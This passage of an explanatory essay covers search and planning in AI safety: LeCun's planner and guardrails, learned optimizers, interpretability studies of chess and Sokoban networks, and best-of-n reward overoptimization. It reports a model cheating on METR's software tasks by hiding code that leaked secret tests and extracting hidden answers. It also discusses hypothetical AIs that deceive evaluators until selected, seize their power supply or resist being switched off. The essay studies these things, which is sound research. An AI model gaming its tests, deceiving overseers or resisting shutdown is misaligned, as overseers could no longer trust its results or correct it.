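According to the post, most safety problems are likely to come from the way the parts interact. The world model only predicts and the built-in drives are simple, so a person could understand each part without being able to foresee what the whole system will do. Safety therefore depends largely on testing, as with self-driving cars, through simulation, deliberate attacks by testers, and redundancy. By the post's rule of thumb, taken from computer engineering, each extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so going from 99% to 99.999% would cost a thousand times as much, and AI may be worse. A commenter called the design "definitely dangerous by default" and expected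 developers to rely on simulated attacks and a supervising process that shuts the system off when its plans look suspicious. Readable plans help with this supervision, but they don't make the objective a good one.

### Replacing the target of a search

A coded objective is easy to change. If the hospital decides that a metre is too close, an engineer changes one number and the next plan uses the new distance. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes doing something similar with trained networks. He assumes that a capable network contains a general search process that can accept different targets, and that it has internal concepts close to the ones people use, such as what the user intends. Researchers would find the search process and the concept they want, then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

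If it worked, this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, in which a network pursues a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Someone would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. In LeCun's planner, the search is already in plain code, so nobody has to find it. But a guardrail about patients still requires someone to identify which of the world model's numbers represent patients.

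Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that trained systems would have such a clean target. A system that can run only $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, so most of the selection happens when it decides which plans to propose. If the proposer was trained under the old objective, a new target won't change how it proposes plans.

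Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a rough guide to the length of the route, whatever the destination. Another commenter gave the chess engine Stockfish as a counterexample. If someone retargeted it to collect as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging who is winning and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Shah eventually accepted that a trained system could have the structure Wentworth described, but he still expected most systems to rely on specialized skills and search only a little.

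The same difficulty affects coded planners as well as search inside networks. AlphaZero's network estimates the chance of winning, so anyone who wanted it to collect pawns instead would have to retrain the network, even though the search code is readable. LeCun's world model has an advantage here because it predicts what will happen regardless of the goal. But his design also has a critic, a network trained to estimate future costs, and after a change of objective it would keep estimating the old costs until it learned the new ones. The design can also include a fast network that learns to imitate the planner's choices, which is a form of amortized search. Adding a guardrail would not change what that network had already learned.

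### Writing the cost function

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, calls the hard-wired part of the objective the intrinsic cost. It says this part must never learn or change, so that the system doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. The paper suggests including something like hunger and pain, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and praise, and discomfort at human pain.

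Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable AI controllable or kind, and that LeCun's suggestions could do the opposite. An AI that avoids a low battery, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to take control of its power supply. Removing the drive to avoid a low battery wouldn't be enough, he says, because an AI that wants to design a better solar cell also has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. People get hungry and still make good colleagues, but Byrnes attributes this to their social instincts, which a designer would have to build into an AI.

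LeCun's paper gives only a few phrases on how to do that, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame for whether it shows human company, joy, praise or pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers then freeze it and put it in the cost module. A scene of drugged people thanking the AI could get top marks for company, joy and praise, and none for pain. The AI might also discover that some odd visual texture scores even better, and spend its time making films with that texture. Freezing the network stops it from drifting but also preserves its mistakes, which the planner could then find.

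The critic is another source of error because it must estimate the cost of plans very unlike those it was trained on. Byrnes compares LeCun's programme to engineering a new intelligent species, and says all other work on such a project should stop until someone works out how to make the species controllable or kind.

LeCun essentially answers that engineers will improve the safeguards as they go. A commenter on the 2022 post read his earlier remarks as a plan for a series of safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly, without needing a full account of human values. This approach is reasonable if failures appear early, while people can still correct them. Byrnes worries about an AI capable enough to hide a failure or resist correction.

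Guardrails are also easier to write for dangers that can be measured. AMI Labs' mission text, reposted by Conffab, lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among its intended uses. Many of the dangers in those settings involve quantities that instruments can measure, such as pressure, temperature or distance, so an engineer can set limits on them. There is no comparable instrument for manipulation or abuse of trust. In his April slides, LeCun states that guardrails "implement safety constraints", but he gives no method for writing one. Because the world model leaves out details, a guardrail can only protect what the model still represents.

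### When the modules blur together

Everything so far assumes that the world model only predicts and the cost module only scores. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* asks whether this separation would last through training. If developers train all the modules together to perform well on tasks, training rewards the world model for predictions that lead to good actions, whether or not they are accurate. The hospital robot's world model might learn to predict that the waiting room is blocked because that prediction leads the robot to act well. Anyone checking the robot's plans would then see a false prediction, even though its behavior was good.

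LeCun doesn't directly say in his paper that the modules should train together, and the post's author corrected an earlier version that said he did. The author still suspected some joint training, partly because the configurator has to learn how to adjust the other modules. The configurator is a particular safety concern because, if it can lower the weight on the patient guardrail from 20 to 8, the robot will cross the waiting room again, even though nobody has touched the guardrail's code. LeCun has suggested keeping such adjustments simple, for instance by letting the configurator change only the relative weights of a few built-in drives. Changing weights is enough to cause the problem in this example, so a safe version would have to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights.

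His recent work gives some reason to expect clearer boundaries between the system's parts. The April slides describe training world models to predict well while keeping their summaries informative, with no reward for completing tasks. They also recommend using reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the critic. DINO-WM, a robot planner in the slides, chooses actions that minimize the distance between a predicted state and a target state. Its diagram shows no guardrail costs, so the example illustrates planning but doesn't test the safety claim.

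Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether a module could become a learned optimizer with a goal of its own. One thought this less likely in a system that already has a planner, because a second planner would add little during training. Another replied that every module has to optimize something to do its job.

### Plans that exploit the world model's errors

A guardrail scores predicted states, so it can fail even when its code is correct. Say the hospital robot's world model doesn't recognize patients lying on trolleys under blankets. A third route, through a day ward, takes 70 seconds and passes close to such patients in five states. Its real cost is $70 + 5 \times 20 = 170$, but its predicted cost is only 70, which is lower than the corridor's 90, so the robot goes through the day ward.

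Comparing more plans makes prediction errors matter more, as it did with Turner's evaluators. Suppose a planner compares plans that all have the same true cost, and its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the plan it picks will look cheaper than it really is by:

| Plans compared | Average underestimate of the chosen plan's cost |
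|---|---|
| 10 | $1.5\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $3.2\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | $4.9\sigma$ |

Errors from ordinary noise grow slowly with more search, and a designer could allow for them by adding a safety margin. That margin won't help with the unseen patients, because the world model is wrong about them every time, and by a large amount.

Errors can also build up over a long plan. In his 2024 slides LeCun argued against language models on the ground that if each token has a chance $e$ of leading the answer astray, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

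$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, that is about 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, which is too pessimistic for a model that can notice and correct its mistakes. His own planner also feeds each prediction into the next, so under the same assumptions its accuracy would decay the same way. Planning at several levels reduces the number of steps, and replanning after each action corrects the robot's estimate of where it is, but neither helps with an action the robot can't undo.

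To handle uncertainty, the world model in LeCun's slides can also predict several plausible futures for each plan, and the planner can choose the plan whose worst future is least bad. That protects against dangers that appear in the predicted futures, but it wouldn't have saved the patients on trolleys, because none of those futures had patients there.

A system could also estimate how reliable its own predictions are, which LeCun expects future AI to do. In his conversation with Manyika, he presents this as a form of curiosity. When the system is uncertain what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. A baby learns about gravity this way by dropping toys from a high chair. A safe robot working around patients should usually do the reverse and avoid actions whose outcomes it can't predict. The same estimate can serve both purposes, but someone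 has to decide where the robot may experiment.

### A test of predictive guardrails

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2026) tests one of LeCun's ideas, that a guardrail should judge actions by their predicted consequences. Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with about a billion weights that monitors another AI agent. ReGuard doesn't search for plans using a world model, so the experiment is only a loose test of LeCun's architecture.

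In the main task, an agent steers a simulated car past obstacles using a written description of the scene. A function $\ell(s)$ gives the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and is negative after a failure. ReGuard learns to estimate how safe the car can remain if it does everything possible to avoid a crash:

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t).$$

Here $z_0$ is the guardrail's internal summary of the situation and $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions. The minimum corresponds to the most dangerous moment of the drive, and the maximum to the best possible response. If ReGuard estimates that the agent's next action would make a crash unavoidable, it substitutes a safer action. Unlike in the hospital robot's sum, progress towards the goal can't offset a crash.

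Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail drive the car on its own:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Given the car's true position and surroundings | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, working from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another model's judgement of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Working from text instead of the simulation's true state raised ReGuard's failure rate by 5.6 percentage points. The guardrail that learned from another model's judgement did far worse, but a version that learned single actions from the guardrail that had access to the true state failed only 16.2% of the time. Feedback quality therefore seems to matter a great deal, and the best feedback came from a source with access to the true state.

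The researchers also had the guardrails supervise other agents and step in only when the guardrails detected danger. A monitor that looked only for an immediate failure often warned too late for the car to recover, even when paired with a good recovery policy. This supports LeCun's choice to apply guardrails to the whole predicted path. In a shopping task, the agent had a $50 budget and could remove only five items from an overfull cart. ReGuard succeeded in seven of eight cases, the same as GPT-4o without special training.

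ReGuard's main weakness in the driving task was underestimating danger. When its own recovery policy would fail after a proposed action, it detected the danger only 56% of the time, which Pandya and colleagues attribute to overestimating how well it could recover. A planner that uses a world model could exploit this kind of error, but ReGuard has no such planner, so this result isn't evidence of that happening. A failure rate of 18.8% would be far too high for a real car. ReGuard also learned in simulators that reliably reported the outcome of every action, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is still hard to provide for many of the jobs people want agents to do.

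## The case that it matters little where the search takes place

LeCun's safety case assumes that the coded planner does all the planning. If a network elsewhere in the system has learned to plan, his guardrails don't constrain its plans, and an overseer may not know those plans exist.

Some alignment researchers therefore think that a visible search module is a poor guide to risk. Looking only for such modules would miss any search inside a network's weights or a synthesized program.

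### Learned optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave this worry its standard form. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, even though it keeps water in a bottle very reliably, because its designer did the optimizing and the cap itself runs no search.

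Gradient descent is an optimizer under this definition, because it searches through possible weights. The network it finds may be more like the bottle cap, using learned rules that work without doing any search. But the network may also run a search of its own, which would make it a learned optimizer. Programmers write the training objective but not the learned optimizer's objective, which is whatever gave good results during training.

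Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. In training, every door is red, so an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things get the same score. Later the agent enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. If it learned to look for red things, it will navigate to the red objects as skilfully as it used to reach doors.

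The definition can be hard to apply. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define", and researchers who study the same network can disagree about whether it searches.

### When training favours internal search

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to estimate when a learned optimizer is likely. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend, and the system will face $N$ kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Training can tune the network for each situation directly, but then it has to divide its effort $N$ ways. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building an internal search that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets a total of

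$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this total largest.

Some invented figures show the effect. Let $P$ be 10,000 and let $f(x) = x^2$, so that stronger searches are increasingly expensive to build.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation from direct tuning | Bits per situation from internal search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,999.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 495 | 10 |
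| 200 | 0 | 100 |

In the model, training puts almost its whole budget into tuning habits when there are two kinds of situation, and all of it into building a search when there are 200. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model makes many questionable simplifications. One is that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which is false of most real tasks.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists other conditions that make a learned optimizer more or less likely. A bias towards simple networks favours one, because a short path-finding procedure can replace a long list of turns. Memory that lasts from one step to the next also helps, as do tasks that involve predicting people, who make plans themselves. A penalty on running time makes a learned optimizer less likely, since an internal search has to run on every use. Gradient descent may also fail to find one, because it improves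 a network in small steps and half a search procedure may be of no use.

Language models seem to meet several of these conditions. They handle varied tasks, they learn from text that people wrote, and their written reasoning serves as a memory. But their size may make them less likely to learn to search, because a network with many weights can store many separate heuristics.

### Programs with objectives of their own

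The simplicity argument is stronger for a program search that favors short programs. Hubinger makes this case in a 2019 post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which builds on work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose a search returns the shortest program that solves an extremely hard task. A powerful optimizer with a simple objective can be very short, so the search is likely to return one. Most simple objectives aren't what the designers wanted. A program with the wrong objective could still score well throughout testing if it was capable enough to predict that a good score would get it selected and let it pursue that objective later.

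Such a program has one handicap. It has to spend time checking whether the test is over, and an honest program doesn't. Christiano had asked whether selecting for speed would therefore weed out deceptive programs. Hubinger takes the fastest program to be the minimal circuit, roughly the smallest arrangement of logic gates that does the job, and argues that selecting for it gives no guarantee:

1. For some tasks, such as classifying an image according to a set of examples supplied with it, the fastest method may be to train a model on the spot and then run it.
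2. Suppose that for at least one of these tasks, the model that comes out of this training is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into one. The minimal circuit for the combined task must contain the training procedure, so on the bad task it will produce a deceptive model and run it.

Selection for speed applies to the whole circuit, including its search for a model, and the fastest search does not return the model that runs fastest. A safety property that the outer program has because of how people selected it may not carry over to the programs it finds.

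One commenter asked why the circuit would learn when it could store the right behaviour directly. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are so many such functions that looking up the answer could take longer than computing it by gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a lookup table wouldn't work there, but still expected a collection of good shortcuts to be faster than learning.

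Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any facts about deception, or even about search. It shows that if a minimal circuit is deceptive on one task in a set, then some single task has a deceptive minimal circuit. Nobody has shown that such a set exists. Christiano's original post, *Open question*, explains that if the unwanted optimizer is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can take the circuit and produce a smaller one that still solves the problem. This rules out most of the obvious ways to prove that minimal circuits are safe.

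The argument so far concerns ideal searches for very capable programs. FunSearch's bin-packing rule is a few lines long and couldn't reason about its own selection. But a milder version of the problem already occurs in programs that do their own search, such as the evolved capture-the-flag code that looks ahead. Such a program searches for whatever its own code scores highly, which may differ from what the evaluator rewarded. An engineer at least has a chance of spotting the difference in source code.

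### Why gradient descent might not favour search

The simplicity argument assumes that training favors short descriptions. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, disputes this for neural networks. Human programmers like short programs because writing code takes time, and the shortest solution to a problem is often an explicit search with a simple objective. Developers of neural networks instead fix the size of the computation in advance. The post gives the example of a limit of at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Within that limit, any calculation used to compare options could have been used for better heuristics instead.

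The post describes exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, where a network might well learn to search because there are few regularities to exploit. The argument also covers only the comparison of many candidates. A network could still steer towards a goal without doing this, as a thermostat steers towards a temperature.

The author suggests that, if this argument is right, an AI that writes C code on request may be more dangerous than an agent trained end to end by gradient descent, because its code, like human programmers' code, will tend to use explicit search to optimize simple, brittle objectives. The author calls this speculative, and it depends on search being the main source of danger. It also leaves out the advantage that people can read the code. Much machine-written code, including the bin-packing rule, also compares only a few options by a fixed formula.

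Most of the replies were about what counts as search. One commenter expected networks to learn many shortcuts along with an efficient search that uses them, and the author agreed that search is a matter of degree. Another commenter objected that listing options and scoring each one is only the crudest kind of search. On this broader definition, a system searches if it can take almost any objective and return a good solution. People do this while considering very few complete solutions, because they spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Wentworth answered in a separate post that search has a recursive structure and that some shortcuts work for almost any goal, a point he also made to Shah. For both reasons, a general search needs less computation than the 2022 post assumes.

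It was unclear whether AlphaZero's network performs search on its own, without the tree search. A commenter thought it clearly did. The author doubted it, but pointed out that the network is trained to imitate a search and so might fail in the same ways. Experiments have since tested a network of this kind.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine built on AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network, which proposes moves, without the tree search. They report a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when the network picks each move in a single pass. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, got lower Lichess ratings, about 2100 to 2300, with some randomness in the openings. Jenner and colleagues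 rate the network at least as strong as one that Ruoss and colleagues trained in 2024 to play without search, using evaluations from the engine Stockfish. Both networks are examples of amortized search, trained on the results of a conventional search.

Strong play alone isn't enough to tell whether the network looks ahead or just recognizes good moves. Jenner and colleagues therefore collected about 22,500 puzzles, each with one winning line, that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They then interfered with Leela's internal activity while it worked on them.

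In one experiment they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that affected which move was best. They ran the network on the changed board, then copied its activity for a single square into a run on the original board. In the middle layers, the square that mattered most was often the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Copying that square's activity in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the target of the first move, even the most influential other square reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

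They also found one component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, which would lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A simple classifier could also read the player's move after next from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

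The first two experiments matter most because they show that the network uses information about future moves to choose the present one. They don't show it comparing several lines of play and keeping the best, which Hubinger's definition requires. The researchers also chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They worked out which move it would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In one set of 8,648 puzzles, the winning move appeared at an earlier layer but not in the final output. When they repeated the 2024 experiments on these "forgotten" puzzles, the look-ahead was still working. The later layers had moved towards safer play, but 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the activity in layer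 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

They also ran the tree search from Leela's training on the same positions, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. So the search would have trained the network to pick the winning move if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. The full engine also finds the winning moves when it searches enough at run time.

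This result counts against the strongest version of the claim that it doesn't matter where the search takes place. Training a network on a search produces an imperfect copy, whose learned habits can lead it to a different answer from the one the search would have found. If engineers test the full engine and then ship only the network to reduce computation, the system they ship will fail in different ways from the one they tested.

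### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Unlike Leela, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan without a tree search to learn from. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Developers trained the network by reward alone and gave it no world model or search code.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to read from a network, for each square, which way the player would next enter it and which way a box would next leave it. Together these readings form a plan, which grows forward from the boxes and backward from the targets and improves if the network gets extra time before its first move.

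To test whether the network acts on the plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route as never used and to point the player down the long one. The player then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

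It is less clear whether this planning is also search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found a plan that drives the network's moves, and six extra steps of thinking time raised its success rate by 4.7%. But they couldn't find where the network stored a value for each plan, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search.

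Some of the same researchers reached a different view in a later study, after tracing the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified 59 channels of the network's memory that hold its plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

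The network builds its plan by extending path segments one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over. When two paths compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this network is a learned optimizer, and that its objective differs from the training objective. The training reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step, but the plan channels don't represent the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter path only because a shorter path tends to connect first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The mismatch is harmless, but it has the same structure as the mismatch in the agent that learned to look for red things instead of doors.

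It is still debatable whether paths that suppress each other amount to an evaluation of plans, and the researchers understand only part of the network, which has only about 1.3 million weights. But it shows that reward training can produce internal planning with a slightly different objective, and that nobody would learn this from the system's design. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents optimize a goal internally.

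### Gaming without an outer search

Specification gaming doesn't depend on where the search takes place. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model worked in a simple loop of reasoning, acting and seeing the result. No outside code generated rival attempts and kept the best. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

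GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such cases:

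| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats. Still, the most favourable scoring gives a figure more than 20 times the least favourable one, so cheating on the tasks that mattered was common enough to make the measurement unreliable.

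A system can therefore game its tests without an outer search, though this doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol searches in its weights. It could have tried out exploits in its written reasoning and learned from the responses to its submissions. It may also have learned to game tests during reward training. Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models as guiding a search through possible chains of thought, and training as putting the successful chains back into the model. If some of those chains were exploits, the model would learn them too. METR didn't test a version with an outer search, so its results can't show whether adding one would make gaming more common.

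### Switching a search off

The best reply is that the location of a search determines how well people can inspect and control it. An engineer can limit a coded search by changing one number, log every candidate and its score, or turn the search off. In Leela, a search budget of a single position makes the engine play its network's first choice. The look-ahead inside the network has no such setting. Researchers needed specially chosen puzzles to detect it, and their classifier recovers one future move, not a record of what the network considered.

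The Sokoban network shows how hard it would be to limit a learned search. Its designers fixed the amount of computing it does per move, but Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that it often walks in circles before a push it can't undo, which gives it extra rounds of computing to improve its plan. Erasing the plan channels comes closest to turning the search off, but it took several studies to find those channels in a very small network, and the network still solved some levels without them. Developers can cap the length of a language model's written reasoning and keep a log of it, but that doesn't limit what happens in the weights during each step.

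Hubinger and colleagues suggest that coded search could also make learned search less likely, because a second tree search inside the network would improve performance less if the system already has one. But Leela's network learned to look ahead even though the system has a tree search, very likely because training rewards the network for predicting what the search will choose. A developer who wants the off switch to remove most of the optimization has to keep the search's results out of the weights, as FunSearch does.

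## Whether more search produces more specification gaming

If Turner's argument is right, increasing the amount of coded search should make specification gaming worse, because a longer search has more chances to find a candidate that the evaluator overrates. This is easiest to test on best-of-n, where a single number sets the amount of search.

### How far best-of-n can move a model

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, but it changes which answers come out. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

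$$D = \sum_y \pi_n(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the chance that the model gives answer $y$ in one draw, and $\pi_n(y)$ is the chance that best-of-n returns it. The divergence is zero if the search changes nothing, and it grows as the search favours answers that the model would rarely give.

To calculate it, rank all possible answers by the evaluator's score, so that each has a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of $n$ draws falls below $u$ only if all of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Then

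$$D = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For 16 draws this gives $2.77 - 0.94 = 1.84$ nats (about 2.6 bits), and for 1,000 draws $6.91 - 1.00 = 5.91$ nats (about 8.5 bits). Nats are the natural-logarithm version of bits. So 62 times as many draws produce only about three times the divergence.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At best, the search returns the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however many draws it makes. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is very unlikely, as with long texts, and inaccurate when the draws start to repeat.

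Best-of-$n$ can return only answers that the model produces, so it can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample. An evolutionary search has no such limit, because it puts earlier candidates into the prompt, which changes what the model is likely to write next.

### Why quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured how true quality changes as the search goes on. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then searched for answers that a small model scored highly and checked how the large one scored them.

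The small model's score kept going up, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, they found that the gain in true quality fits

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the evaluator. Setting the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The whole gain is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the divergence.

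Divergence grows so slowly with the number of draws that the fall after the peak can be very gentle. If the peak comes at 1,000 draws, then under the formula 60,000 draws still keep 91% of the gain, and it would take about 50 billion to lose all of it. With a worse evaluator, whose peak comes at 16 draws, about 4,200 draws would erase the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 draws and then tested it successfully at 60,000, so the 50 billion figure is far outside the range they checked.

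Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in quality. If the evaluator's score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, but by less than their scores suggest. When quality and error have equal variance, half of any improvement in score is real on average. For quality to fall, the evaluator has to be wrong in a particular way about the answers it scores highest. Gao and colleagues suspect that the search reaches answers unlike any the evaluator was trained on. For example, an evaluator might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when it no longer improves the answer.

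Over-optimization was less severe when the evaluator was larger or trained on more data. Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-weight model started out better than a 1.2-billion-weight one and gained less from the search, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

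Gao and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning against the same evaluators. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so they warn against using divergence to compare different kinds of optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the evaluator's score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak in true quality. This is some evidence against the idea that one kind of optimization must be much more prone to gaming than another.

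### How the evaluator limits useful search

The rise and fall is not universal. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as the number of draws increases. Although they call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The evaluator's errors determine which of these occurs.

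An invented example makes the turning point concrete. Suppose that an answer's true quality equals its percentile in the evaluator's ranking, except that the answers at the very top are exploits worth nothing. If exploits make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the model's answers, the average quality of the best of $n$ is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}.$$

| Draws | Average quality, 5% exploits | Average quality, 0.1% exploits |
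|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at 4 draws with the first evaluator and at about 31 with the second, so making exploits 50 times rarer allows only about eight times as much search before quality drops. Quality also falls much more steeply than in Gao's curves, because these exploits are worthless and outrank every good answer.

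Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it. HedgeTune can set the number of draws, or it can soften the selection rule so that the top-scoring answer wins often but not always. In one simulation where the evaluator misranked only the top 5% of answers, the softer rule raised average quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws upward. Finding the threshold requires true quality scores for a sample of answers, which are available only if there is a slower, better judge than the evaluator.

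*From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper, tries pessimism instead, which generally means marking down answers whose scores look unreliable. Its method uses one existing reward model without retraining it. Another remedy is to gather fresh labels during optimization. Gao and colleagues calculate that, for reinforcement learning, doing this in $k$ rounds would improve the final result by $\beta d \ln k$, if the curve keeps the same shape in every round.

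How much search an evaluator can support also depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model a search whose evaluator has learned from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much answers vary in quality and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The data limit comes from a simple count. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and in this model the evaluator knows nothing about the rest, so the best it can do is pick a winner from the relevant ones it has seen.

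More search can help until it reaches the data limit. Beyond that it brings no further gain, and with a real evaluator it may do harm. The divergence of best-of-n is roughly $\ln n - 1$, so the useful number of draws grows about in proportion to the relevant data. The gain grows far more slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-weight reward model label the data, trained evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and searched through up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. Peak quality followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for the smallest evaluator. But plain $\ln M$ fitted that evaluator's results almost as well, and slightly better once the researchers added noise to the labels. The returns clearly diminish steeply, but the exact formula is less certain.

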